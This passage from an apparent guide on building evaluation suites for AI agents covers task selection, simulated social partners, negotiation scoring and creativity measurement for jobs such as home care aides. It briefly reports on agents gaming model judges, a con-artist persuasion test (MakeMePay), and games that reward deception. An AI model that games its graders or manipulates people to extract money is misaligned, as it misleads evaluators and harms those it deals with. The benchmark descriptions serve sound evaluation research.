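| All 22 major occupation groups | Take each group in turn | 23 |
| Niche occupations | Add actions that broader tiers miss | 9 |
| Fluids, cloth, cutting and similar | Strengthen the weakest capabilities | 8 |
| Everyday activities | Improve the worst-served of 14 domains | 20 |

The last tier uses time instead of money, because much of the cooking, cleaning and caring that people do is unpaid. The American Time Use Survey estimates how long the population spends on each of 465 activities. Aggarwal and Welleck kept hours and dollars separate, since combining them would have required an arbitrary exchange rate. This is a sensible way to keep wages from determining how much care work counts, but weighting by hours favors tasks that take longer. Noticing that a client's walking frame is out of reach takes a second, so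 it would get almost no weight.

The selection depended on what counted as a requirement. Aggarwal and Welleck also ran the selection with only the physics requirements and with only the robot requirements. Each run chose 120 groups, and the three runs together produced 195 different ones. So far they have built 25 of the 120 simulations in the main selection. The optimization chose the 120 to work as a set, so the 25 may not represent physical work as well as the full set would.

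Splitting a task into separately tested steps can overstate an agent's ability to do jobs like the aide's. If a bath has 20 steps and an agent does each one correctly 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, it completes the whole bath without a mistake only 0.95^20, or 36%, of the time. A suite that tests the steps separately would still report 95%. Some of the difficulty also lies outside the individual steps, such as judging that the client is too tired for a bath today, or washing her arm while she is embarrassed and trying to cover herself. The formula preserves a task's total economic value when it splits the task, but it assigns all the value of the physical part to the pieces and none to combining them.

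This problem is smaller in RoboWorld than its method might suggest, because its simulations are whole scenes, such as a welding cell, and no frontier model has completed any of its test tasks. A designer who splits jobs more finely could keep at least one long task per job, such as the entire morning visit, and use the separate steps to find where the agent fails.

### Asking people what they want done

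Measures of time and money describe work that people already do, including work they enjoy. In *BEHAVIOR-1K*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead asked people what they would like a robot to do for them.

Li and colleagues took 540 activities from American, European and multinational time-use surveys. Such surveys favor frequent, time-consuming activities, so they added candidates from more than 180,000 titles of WikiHow articles, which give instructions for practical tasks. They then removed everything their simulator or task language could not handle. For example, they excluded steaming clothes because of its physics, sweetening food because it requires taste, and asking for a raise because it involves another person. After removing duplicates and including the 100 activities from an earlier version, they had 2,090 activities.

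The survey had 1,461 respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online jobs for pay. Each questionnaire asked about 50 activities, and respondents rated from 1 to 10 how much they wanted a robot to do each one. Every activity received 50 ratings. Four questions appeared twice, and Li and colleagues rejected people whose two answers differed by more than two points on at least two of these questions. They found no significant difference when they asked about an "assistant" or "automation" instead of a robot.

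Average scores ranged from 1.9 to 9.3. Tedious chores such as scrubbing the bathroom floor scored highest, and games scored lowest. For the final suite of 1,000 activities, Li and colleagues kept the 909 with the highest scores and added 91 that researchers had picked for the earlier version.

The survey gives good evidence that people want help with cleaning, but it can't show whether they want a robot to help care for their parents. Li and colleagues removed activities involving other people before the survey, so respondents couldn't rank tasks such as bathing a client or settling a family quarrel. Most respondents were also below retirement age, and only 5.7% reported a disability. Their average score would probably underrate help with getting dressed, because most of them don't need help that a few people need every day. Li and colleagues suggest separate surveys of older and disabled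 people, and anyone designing a home care suite would have to start with one.

### Choosing tasks by hand

For TheAgentCompany, a suite of 175 tasks in a simulated software company, Xu and colleagues used statistics to choose the setting and their own judgment to choose the tasks. They multiplied the number of workers in each job category by the median salary. General and operations managers, registered nurses, software developers and financial managers were among the categories that ranked high. They dropped nurses because the suite is purely digital and nursing involves a lot of physical labor. A software company could accommodate most of the remaining work.

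The task ideas came from O*NET's task lists, the researchers' own experience of the jobs, and brainstorming with language models. Twenty computer science students, software engineers and project managers then spent about 3,000 hours over more than two months building the tasks. Each builder had to provide a screenshot proving that a correct solution would get full marks. The lead authors reviewed the code, and someone who had not built the tasks checked whether the points matched the importance of each step.

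Hand curation allows this kind of care, and a person who has done a job can include details that no database lists. But nobody can say what share of the work the 175 tasks represent. Xu and colleagues warn that they did not cover the full range of tasks in any occupation, and that relying on their own experience may have produced tasks that differ from those in real companies. Other researchers can repeat RoboWorld's calculation, but it rests on a language model's estimates of how people divide up their work.

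Both TheAgentCompany and BEHAVIOR-1K also excluded tasks that were hard to build or grade. Xu and colleagues admit that their tasks are fairly straightforward because programs had to score them, and that they left out creative work such as brainstorming new products. Li and colleagues applied their filter before the survey, so the preference scores don't cover the tasks it removed. In both cases, the tasks most likely to be excluded were the kinds existing suites already lacked.

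Aggarwal and Welleck handled this better by choosing their 120 groups without regard to what current simulators could support. A designer can do the same with the 100 tasks for aides, electricians and event planners by fixing the number for each skill group before asking which ones a program can grade. If only 12 of the 28 social tasks turn out to be gradable, it is tempting to fill the other 16 places with calendar and record-keeping tasks. The suite would still have 100 tasks, but it would no longer represent the three jobs. Leaving the 16 places empty and publishing the list of missing tasks is more honest, and it also gives the next designer somewhere to start.

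## Building social tasks

In the suite for aides, electricians and event planners, 28 of the 100 tasks test social skills, including one about the disagreement over baths. To build that task, a designer has to decide what each person wants and knows, how long they can talk, who plays the other people, and what counts as a good result.

Many designers start from a method that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues introduced in *SOTOPIA* (2023). Two characters meet in a setting that both know about, such as a patio where an antique chair is for sale at $100. Each also has a private goal, such as buying the chair for $80 or selling it for $90. Their relationship determines how much they know about each other, so friends can read each other's profiles except for the secrets, while strangers can read nothing. In each turn a character can speak, make a gesture, do something physical, stay silent or leave, all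 in text. The scene ends when somebody leaves or after 20 turns, which is enough for people to finish most of the tasks.

GPT-4 wrote the characters and scenarios, and the researchers checked and edited them. Each of the 90 scenarios had five pairs of characters, which made 450 tasks.

### Writing the bathing task

The bathing task has three people instead of two. The agent plays the aide, and its partners play the client and the daughter:

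| Role | Goal | Private knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Aide (the agent) | A schedule that both women accept and that fits the visit | The care plan and the length of the visit |
| Client | Two baths a week | She nearly fell getting out of the tub last month and has told nobody |
| Daughter | A bath every morning | A neighbor told her that her mother smells |

The agent's instructions leave out the near fall and the neighbor. The daughter wants her mother to be clean, and the client wants to stay out of the tub, so a wash at the basin on most mornings would suit them both. The agent can work this out only by asking questions, whereas if its instructions included both facts, it would only have to solve a scheduling puzzle.

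The partners need instructions about when to reveal what they know. The daughter might mention the neighbor only if the aide asks what worries her, and the client might mention the near fall only if the aide asks about the bath itself. With three people, a 20-turn limit would give each six or seven turns, so a limit of 30 is more realistic.

### Scoring the agreement

The designer then gives each possible agreement points for each person. The points below are invented, but for a real suite the designer would have to ask clients, families and aides what matters to them. The aide's points reflect how much time a plan takes and how likely it is to last.

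| Outcome | Client | Daughter | Aide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 30 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| A bath every morning | 0 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Four baths a week | 35 | 50 | 50 | 135 |
| Two baths a week | 100 | 0 | 60 | 160 |
| Two baths a week and a wash at the basin on other mornings | 85 | 80 | 80 | 245 |

A designer can score an outcome by dividing its total by the best possible total, as Albayaydh and Zhao do in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026). An agent that persuades everyone to compromise on four baths a week scores 135 / 245, or 55%. An agent that hears about the near fall and the neighbor and suggests the basin scores 245 / 245, or 100%. An agent that achieves nothing still gets 50 / 245, or 20%, so the designer should publish that figure too.

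The total can mislead because two baths a week and nothing else would score 65%, more than the compromise of four baths, but would leave the daughter worse off than no agreement. She would probably call the agency at noon to overturn it. The scoring rule should therefore also require that nobody ends up with fewer points than they would have had without an agreement. This limit matters most for the client, because it is her body. A bath every morning gives her 0 points instead of 30, so it should fail however happy it makes her daughter.

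### Keeping offers apart from conversation

To look up these points, a program needs the terms the three people agreed on, which are often hard to identify from a conversation. For example, "What about four times a week?" could be an offer or just a question.

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, avoided the problem by giving each model separate tools for making an offer, answering one and sending a message. Only offers and acceptances count. If the buyer will pay at most b, the seller will take at least s, and they agree on a price p, then

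buyer's gain = b − p, and seller's gain = p − s.

If the buyer's limit is $100, the seller's limit is $60 and they agree on $70, the buyer gains $30 and the seller $10, so the buyer captures 75% of the $40 available. A price of $105 breaks the buyer's limit, and checking this doesn't require a judge to read the chat. Some scenarios set the buyer's limit below the seller's, so that the right result is no deal, to catch models that will agree to anything.

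Bergemann and colleagues scored 15,000 negotiations between five models in this way. The most successful model asked for far more than it needed and then conceded gradually. It captured the largest share of the gains and closed the most deals. A model that conceded quickly did worst on both measures when it was the buyer.

Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 negotiations per condition with each of two models. When the models simply talked, without making separate structured offers, the program that checked the transcripts for agreements missed some of them. After an audit, one model's success rate was about 97%, close to the 100% it reached with structured offers. Most of the much larger gap in the unaudited figures came from the program's mistakes.

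For the bathing task, the agent could fill in a short form with the number of baths and the plan for other mornings, and each partner could accept or refuse it. This would be enough to score the agreement, but it would not show whether the aide embarrassed the client by repeating the neighbor's remark in front of her.

### Judging how the agent behaved

SOTOPIA scores an agent's behavior on seven dimensions. Goal completion, believability and knowledge gained are scored from 0 to 10. Relationship and financial benefit are scored from −5 to 5, because a conversation can make either worse. Keeping secrets and following social rules are scored from −10 to 0, because people notice these only when someone fails to do them.

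Zhou, Zhu and colleagues compared the scores GPT-4 gave with human ratings of 200 conversations. When models played the characters, the correlation was 0.71 for goal completion but only 0.22 for secrets. Such a judge could easily miss the embarrassing remark. Here too, a program may do better, for example by checking whether any message the client can read mentions the neighbor.

On 20 especially hard tasks, people scored higher than GPT-4 on goal completion. GPT-4 averaged 4.85 with human partners, while people averaged 5.95 with GPT-4 and 6.15 with each other. GPT-4 bargained poorly. It sometimes opened by offering its target price of $454, so any further haggling pushed the price above the target. A person with the same target opened at $400.

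These scores are from a 2023 model, but researchers still use the tasks, now often for training. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) used GPT-4's ratings as a training signal, and a small model trained this way completed as many social goals as GPT-4, according to those ratings. But the paper also reported that model judges overestimate agents trained for social interaction. The same risk exists in *SAVOIR* (2026), where GPT-4o supplied the first training conversations, played the partner in one of the two test settings, and graded the results. An agent could score well there by learning to give responses that GPT-4o rates highly.

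*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), which shares two authors with SOTOPIA, tries to measure social skill without a judge. Models play 22 games of bargaining, bluffing, alliances and hidden roles, and the rules decide who wins. Some of the games reward deception, a skill that job databases leave out. In a tournament of ten models, the one that came last overall came first in three games, so a single score for social skill would have hidden much of the variation between games.

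He and colleagues also had a model judge the same games using SOTOPIA's scores. The model agreed with the rules in 92.5% of comparisons between players. This is encouraging for model judges, but it is easier to see who won a game than whether the daughter felt the aide had listened to her.

### Who plays the client and the daughter

| Partner | Cost | Main advantage | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|---|
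| Scripted | High for writing, almost nothing per run | Every agent gets the same lines | Cannot respond to anything the writers did not foresee |
| Simulated | Low | Can respond to anything | Gives in too easily, reveals too much, slips into the other role |
| Human | High for every conversation | Reacts as people do | Varies between people and may not care about the outcome |

*SOCIALEVAL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used scripted partners. Screenwriters wrote 153 branching stories, and at each branch the model picks the main character's next line from about two options. Models tended to pick the friendlier line even where it led to failure. The best model reached the character's goal less often than the average human participant, by 23.8 percentage points in Chinese and 17.2 in English. This method gives every model the same story. However, the model never has to come up with its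 own lines, and in the bathing task an option such as "Is it the tub you don't like?" would give away the solution.

Human partners avoid this but are expensive. Testing five agents three times each on 28 social tasks takes 420 conversations. If every conversation lasts 15 minutes and needs two people, like the bathing task, that is 210 hours of paid time. The designer must pay again for every new agent. Most suites therefore use simulated partners.

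### How simulated partners differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators in the role of the customer, using the same agent throughout. The 165 tasks covered customer service for airlines and shops. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks.

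The simulators made the agent's work easier in several ways. A simulated customer might give a name, e-mail address, order number and date in the first message, whereas a person would just write that they need help with a return. Simulators were also more polite and patient. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. Only 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29% for people. When the agent made a mistake, people were more likely to complain, while simulators tended to try another approach.

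Zhou, Sun and colleagues told a simulator about these differences and asked it to behave more like people. Some of its habits improved, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with other people.

The simulator's faults also depend on whom it represents. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) worked with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulators were the poorest substitute for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. Designers should expect similar problems when they simulate a client in her eighties, since neither study tested how well simulators imitate frail older people.

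### Making simulated customers harder to persuade

Sales tasks expose these faults because a customer is supposed to resist. In *Sell More, Play Less*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) built SalesLLM, a suite of 1,805 sales conversations in Chinese and English, and trained a model called CustomerLM to play the customer. They first trained a small model on more than 8,000 sales dialogues involving crowdworkers. They then found turns in which it sounded like an assistant or a salesperson, corrected them, and used 268 pairs of original and corrected turns to train it to prefer the corrections.

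To measure role inversion (the customer starting to act as the seller), one study gave each simulator part of a conversation from a human sales contractor and had it write the customer's next turn. GPT-4o took the wrong role in 17.44% of turns and CustomerLM in 8.8%. Two other models built specifically to simulate users did worse than GPT-4o.

CustomerLM also needed to be hard enough to persuade. Su and colleagues wrote five levels of resistance into the customer's instructions, from cooperative to adversarial, and the average score of six sales models fell from 6.79 to 4.98 out of 10. Half of that score is the customer's willingness to buy at the end. This apparently did not just repeat the willingness preset in the instructions, which averaged 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1 in conversations that ended in a sale and 0.31 in the others.

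Changing the simulator also changed the ranking. The 15 sales models' scores with GPT-4o as the customer correlated with their scores with CustomerLM at only 0.24 in English and 0.57 in Chinese. One small model rose from eighth to first in Chinese. SalesLLM's scores match human ratings well, with an average correlation of 0.86, but the raters were reading simulated conversations. Their agreement supports the scoring but is little evidence of whether real customers would behave like CustomerLM.

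In *SmartSalesBench*, Teja, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tried to keep customers in character without special training. Their 12 phone buyers each have a budget, a fear, and a particular argument that can win them over. Before each reply, the system adds two relevant facts about the buyer to the instructions. A model judge scores the resistance in each customer turn from 1 to 10, and an average below 4 means the character has broken down.

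Teja and colleagues used this score to choose a model for their main experiments. With one candidate, 70.7% of conversations ended in a purchase, but this may not show skill at selling, because the same model seems to have written both sides of the conversation and its buyers had the lowest resistance of the four candidates. They instead chose the model whose buyers had the highest resistance, 7.47, and whose purchase rate was 26.2%.

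It is less clear how well their method prevents role inversion. For the same four models, they report rates of 0.12% to 1.15% in one place and 7.03% to 13.39% in another. Their definition of role inversion also includes giving in without a reason, so neither set of rates can be compared with SalesLLM's. They have not yet tested the buyers without the added facts.

A designer can test the simulated daughter before testing any agent. One check is to pair her with a deliberately bad aide that repeats "twice a week is enough" and never asks a question. If she often accepts, she is too easy to persuade. Another check is to count how often she mentions the neighbor before anyone asks.

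### Reading a person and choosing what to say

An agent can fail the bathing task because it never understands the daughter, or because it understands her but says the wrong thing. A score for the final agreement does not distinguish between these failures.

Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026) test them separately in *PERSO*, using real arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Posters award a delta to replies that change their view. Zamani and colleagues selected 200 discussions in which the poster answered two people and gave a delta to only one.

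In the test of word choice, a model sees the original post and both replies and has to pick the reply that earned the delta. In the test of how well it reads people, the model sees the post and one reply and has to predict the poster's belief, emotion and intention in the next message, choosing each from four options. There are 1,200 of these questions. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the options from the poster's actual answer.

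The best model slightly outperformed the best of three human participants at picking the successful reply, but the best human was better at predicting the poster's beliefs and intentions. The human results also suggest that these are partly separate skills, since the participant who scored highest at choosing replies (75%) was not the one who scored highest at predicting beliefs and intentions (85% on each).

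The comparison with humans is only a rough indication because it used three computer science students and 20 pairs of replies, so one more correct answer would add five percentage points. Successful replies were also 56% longer on average, so a model could do fairly well by choosing the longer reply. Picking the better of two replies is also easier than writing one. The split is still useful, though. In the bathing task, the tester could pause after the daughter's third message, ask the agent what she is worried about, and compare its answer with what it says to her next.

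### Tests of persuasion by AI companies

OpenAI has used the same forum to test persuasion. Its system cards from early 2025 (the safety reports that accompany new models) describe a test in which its models wrote replies to ChangeMyView posts. Human raters scored how persuasive the models' replies and people's replies were, without knowing which were which. OpenAI then calculated the probability that a model's reply would be rated higher than a person's. In another test, MakeMePay, one model played a con artist and tried to get money from a second model that had $100. OpenAI counted how often the con artist succeeded and how much it took.

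Neither test measures whether a person changed their mind. The raters judge arguments meant for somebody else, and the victim in MakeMePay is a simulated partner that may give in too easily. PERSO's deltas are better evidence because they come from the person being persuaded, but that person was replying to people, not to a model. A more direct test would ask people their opinion before and after talking to the model, and again some weeks later.

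In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories that its safety framework tracks.

### Agents as teammates

An aide also has to work with nurses, supervisors and other aides. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, built 240 tasks that test eight parts of teamwork, including refusing unsafe shortcuts, handling conflict and helping without being asked. They released 160 tasks and kept the other 80 as a private test set.

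Each task has a scripted teammate who causes a problem. The agent can write anything in response. Model judges sort its message into one of a few categories, such as "complies" or "challenges", and the teammate answers with the line written for that category. This lets the teammate react while keeping its words controlled. Two people who labeled a sample of the messages chose the same category as the judges 82.5% of the time. A program checks the final result.

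Wu and colleagues run each task in three versions: the agent works alone with all the facts, in a team where everyone behaves well, or in a team where a scripted teammate causes the problem. Only tasks the agent can solve alone count toward its score. The same method would work for the bathing task. If an agent knows about the near fall and the neighbor and still doesn't think of the basin, it has a planning problem, so its failure with the family is weak evidence about its social skill.

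All 19 models scored 20.2 to 46.6 points lower when a teammate caused trouble than when the team was well-behaved. The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed at least 93% of the tests of refusing unsafe shortcuts and reporting misconduct, but only 45% of the emotional intelligence tests, in which a colleague who knows something important gets upset and withdraws. This resembles the case where the aide offends the daughter before she has mentioned the neighbor.

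The agents did worst at handling conflict, where they fully passed 14% of the tests. They asked what their teammate needed in 99% of runs, then accepted the teammate's weaker offer in 81%. But the scoring is strict. An agent gets full marks only if it stands firm and reaches the best agreement, half marks if it stands firm but doesn't fully succeed, and none if it gives in. The agreements still kept most of the points available to both sides, so the same conversations would score much better on the efficiency measure in the bathing example.

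### Acting and social skill

Most of these tests are open to the objection that acting out a scene is not the same as having social skill. Nobody in the scene has anything to lose, and the agent never has to deal with the daughter again after the last turn. A written scene also leaves out gestures and touch, although the OECD's scale treats having a body as part of social interaction. An agent that writes good dialogue for an aide might therefore still deal badly with a real family.

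The usual response is to use human partners. SOTOPIA did this in its hardest tasks, and GPT-4 was weak at bargaining there too. However, the human partners were also playing characters, as were the 451 customers in the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues. Such studies show how people talk to an agent, but not how they act when their own money or family is involved.

Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, reports that a sales agent that did better with simulated customers also did better with real ones. The agent, his company's Javo, scored 7.01 on the English part of SalesLLM, compared with 6.21 for the best general-purpose model. Over five months, 100 websites then randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, to an agent running on a leading general-purpose model, to no agent or, on some sites, to human sales staff. Among visitors who used the chat, Javo's rate of sales and qualified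 leads was 21.6% higher than the other agent's and about the same as the human staff's (11.26% against 11.20%).

That is the best available answer to the objection, but it needs independent confirmation. Tannenbaum founded the company that sells Javo, and nobody outside it reviewed the statistics. The revenue figures are also odd. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent and 16.9% higher than with the other agent, which implies that it was about 6% lower with the other agent than with none. That is a large loss from a chat window that 92% of visitors never used. Even if the results hold, they cover only two AI agents, both in sales.

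Nobody has done anything similar for care work. Until someone does, a designer can follow the advice of Zhou, Sun and colleagues to compare many agents using simulated partners, then repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people and report whether the agents' ranking stays the same. For the bathing task, those people should include some who have arranged care for a parent, because they are more likely to argue as the daughter would.

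## Building creative tasks

The suite for aides, electricians and event planners needs 20 creative tasks, one of which is planning an activity for the bored client. In *The Creative Mind*, the philosopher Margaret Boden defined creativity as the ability to produce ideas or artifacts that are new, surprising and valuable. The OECD's creativity scale starts from the same three qualities. A plan can have one of these qualities without the others. For example, alphabetizing the contents of the fridge would surprise the client but wouldn't benefit her.

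Each quality needs its own measurement. To measure newness, a tester has to compare the idea with other ideas. Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. It is hard to tell whether an idea is new to a language model, because the model was trained on a large part of the internet. It is more practical to compare the idea with the answers that other agents and people give to the same brief.

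A tester can measure surprise by asking judges, before they read any plans, to write down the three activities they expect, and then counting the plans that propose something else. Value is the hardest to measure because only people who know clients like this one can say whether she would enjoy the afternoon.

### Writing the brief

If the brief only says "plan something nice for an older woman", one agent may send a sentence and another a twelve-page program, and nobody can compare them fairly. If it says "plan an hour of sorting photographs", there is nothing left to invent. The brief should fix the circumstances and the format but leave the idea open:

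| Part of the brief | Content |
|---|---|
| Work description | Plan a 40-minute activity for Thursday's visit. The client must be able to do it sitting down, and it must cost less than $10. |
| Provided material | A list of what is in the house and a page about the client. She dispatched buses for thirty years, hates gardening, and has a grandson who just moved to the town where she grew up. |
| Deliverable | One plan of 150 to 200 words, with the materials and the first step. |

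The details about the client help judges tell whether a plan is specific to her. For example, sorting photographs would suit most people in their eighties, but very few other people would be suited to drawing a map of her home town from memory for her grandson to follow on foot while they talk on the phone. The brief contains no sample activity because both agents and people would probably copy it.

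A trial with ten people shows whether the brief works. If eight of them propose the same thing, it is probably too narrow.

### Tests of divergent thinking

The quickest way to test creativity is to skip the brief and measure divergent thinking, which means producing many different answers to an open question. In the alternative uses test, which the psychologist J. P. Guilford developed in the 1960s, people have a few minutes to list uses for an object such as a brick. Scorers count the uses (fluency), the categories they fall into (flexibility) and how rare they are (originality). If 40 of 100 people write "doorstop" and one writes "grind it up for paint", the paint answer scores higher for originality. A tester who compares people with models should ask both for the same number of uses and ignore fluency.

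Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021) proposed an even shorter test in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*. A person writes ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program takes the first seven valid ones and calculates how far apart each pair is in meaning, using the contexts in which the words appear in a large collection of text. The score is the average distance over the 21 pairs, multiplied by 100, so a list with "cat" and "thimble" scores higher than the same list with "cat" and "dog".

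These tests are cheap to run, and many people have taken them, so human scores are easy to find. They mostly measure novelty, and the word test doesn't measure value at all. A program that draws random nouns from a dictionary would probably do well on it. Models' training data also includes many published answers about bricks, so it is better to ask about a less common object, such as a shower stool. A high score still shows only that an agent can avoid obvious answers, not that it can use an unusual idea to plan a pleasant afternoon.

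### Ratings by independent experts

Finished products need human judges. The standard procedure is the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile published in 1982. It assumes that a product is creative to the extent that suitable judges independently agree it is.

Everyone completes the same task. The judges know the field, but they receive no definition of creativity and do not discuss the products. Each judge sees the products in a different random order and rates them against each other, not against the best work ever made. The judges also rate technical quality and appeal separately, so the researcher can check whether they simply rated well-made products as creative.

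The researcher then checks how well the judges agree. If the average correlation between two judges is r, the reliability of the average rating from k judges is

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

If judges' ratings have a modest correlation of 0.3 with each other, a panel of five has a reliability of 0.68 and a panel of ten has 0.81. A larger panel can therefore make up for disagreement between judges, but it requires a lot of work. Five agents attempting 20 creative tasks three times each produce 300 products. If ten judges each spend three minutes on every product, the judging takes 150 hours of work.

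The judges score each plan against the others in its batch, so a plan that gets 6 out of 7 among weak plans might get 3 among strong ones. To compare this year's agents with next year's, the tester has to include some of the same plans in both batches. Even when the judges agree, they may be wrong, because they may share a taste that the client doesn't.

### Blind comparison with commissioned work

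An employer usually wants to know whether the agent's work is as good as a professional's. To find out, the tester pays professionals to answer the same brief and removes anything that identifies the maker. Judges then see one human and one AI product in random order and choose the one they prefer. OpenAI's GDPval uses such comparisons for many kinds of office work.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran a blind comparison of human and AI fiction in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. Graduate-trained writers and several AI models wrote short passages in the style of well-known authors. When the models had only instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages, while ordinary readers were divided. After the researchers trained a model further on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI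 passages. The result of a blind comparison therefore depends heavily on who judges and how the tester prepared the model, and both should be published with the score.

Judges may prefer a plan for its idea or for its clear layout, so it helps to ask them to explain their choice in a sentence. At the end, the tester can ask them to guess which products came from an AI. If they usually guess correctly, the comparison was not really blind.

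### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) also compares agents with paid professionals, but its judges know which product a human made. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, assembled 240 freelance projects, including animations, logos, music, floor plans and games. They recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, a site where clients hire people for single jobs, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They added a smaller number of projects from other sources.

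Each project has a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. Each brief has the same three parts as the brief for the activity plan. One brief is for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and the only input supplied is the voice-over. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

Judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and give it one of three scores:

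| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | A reasonable client would not accept it as the commissioned work |
| 2 | It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it |
| 3 | As for 2, and its overall quality is higher than the professional's |

The majority of three judges decides. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that get a 2 or a 3. Judges overlook small flaws if the professional's version has similar ones.

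Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet the listed requirements and still fall short of professional standards. Results from the research group Epoch AI support this finding. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own workplace, including graphic design, and the best two models averaged 65% on the scoring checklist. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on such tasks, and none met the standard for employees.

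RLI's judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree on 95% of them, because both would fail nearly everything. The researchers' own checks are better evidence of the judges' accuracy. They reviewed every pass, and when they judged a random sample of 50 projects again, they found no good work that the judges had rejected.

In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent was Manus, which succeeded on 2.5% of projects. It earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so it succeeded mainly on cheaper projects. Across all agents, judges found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables and missing parts in 35.7%. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The few successes were mostly creative work, such as sound effects, logos and advertisements.

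Agents have improved quickly since then. The mid-2026 scores below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the November scores from comparisons that Anthropic published with its newest model.

| Date | Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
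| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Some of the early improvement probably came from better test conditions. In 2025, agents could spend at most $30 per project. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave them up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second agent that criticized each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out.

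The choice of projects affects the score in both directions. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, so the score may understate how much freelance work agents can do. They also left out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the remaining projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that agents could take over a whole profession.

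RLI mainly measures the value aspect of creativity. A Halloween advertisement can pass even if it looks like many others, as long as a reasonable client would accept it.

### Measuring variety

A single good product can hide this problem. Suppose an agent proposes the home-town map and the judges love it. If the home care agency then asks for plans for 200 clients, the agent might reuse the same idea and have 160 of them draw maps.

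Models' creative answers can fall within a narrow range. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver."

To measure variety, a tester collects n answers to the same brief and compares every pair:

V = (sum of the distances between all pairs) / (number of pairs), where the number of pairs is n × (n − 1) / 2.

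In the simplest version, the distance is 0 if two plans contain the same idea and 1 if they don't. Here are invented results for one agent in ten separate sessions and for ten aides who each wrote one plan:

| Idea | Agent | Aides |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting photographs | 8 | 3 |
| Drawing the home-town map | 1 | 2 |
| Writing down family recipes | 1 | 2 |
| Recording stories about the buses | 0 | 1 |
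| Planning a birthday lunch | 0 | 1 |
| Judging a radio quiz | 0 | 1 |

Ten plans make 45 pairs. The agent's eight photograph plans make 28 matching pairs, so V = 17 / 45, or 0.38. The aides' plans make five matching pairs, so V = 40 / 45, or 0.89.

With thousands of plans, a program can calculate the distances instead. It turns each plan into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts the similarity of two lists from 1 to get the distance between them. This is faster, but plans written in the same tone may be rated as similar even when their ideas differ, so somebody should sort a sample by hand to check the results. The tester should also leave out plans that the judges rejected, because nonsensical plans can differ greatly from one another.

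Recent experiments have found that models' creative answers can be high in quality but low in variety. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. On the alternative uses test, the models' answers were at least as original as people's when scored one at a time. But answers from different models resembled each other much more than answers from different people did.

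*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 100,000 people on the word test. GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, but the more creative half of the participants scored higher on average than any model. One version of GPT-4 put "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists, but this repetition didn't affect its score because the test scores each list separately. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents, but scoring lists separately could also hide repetition in newer ones.

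The effect also occurs when people use a model for ideas. *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalyzed experiments in which ChatGPT had improved the average rating of people's ideas. In one, participants had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, and nine people who used ChatGPT independently named theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

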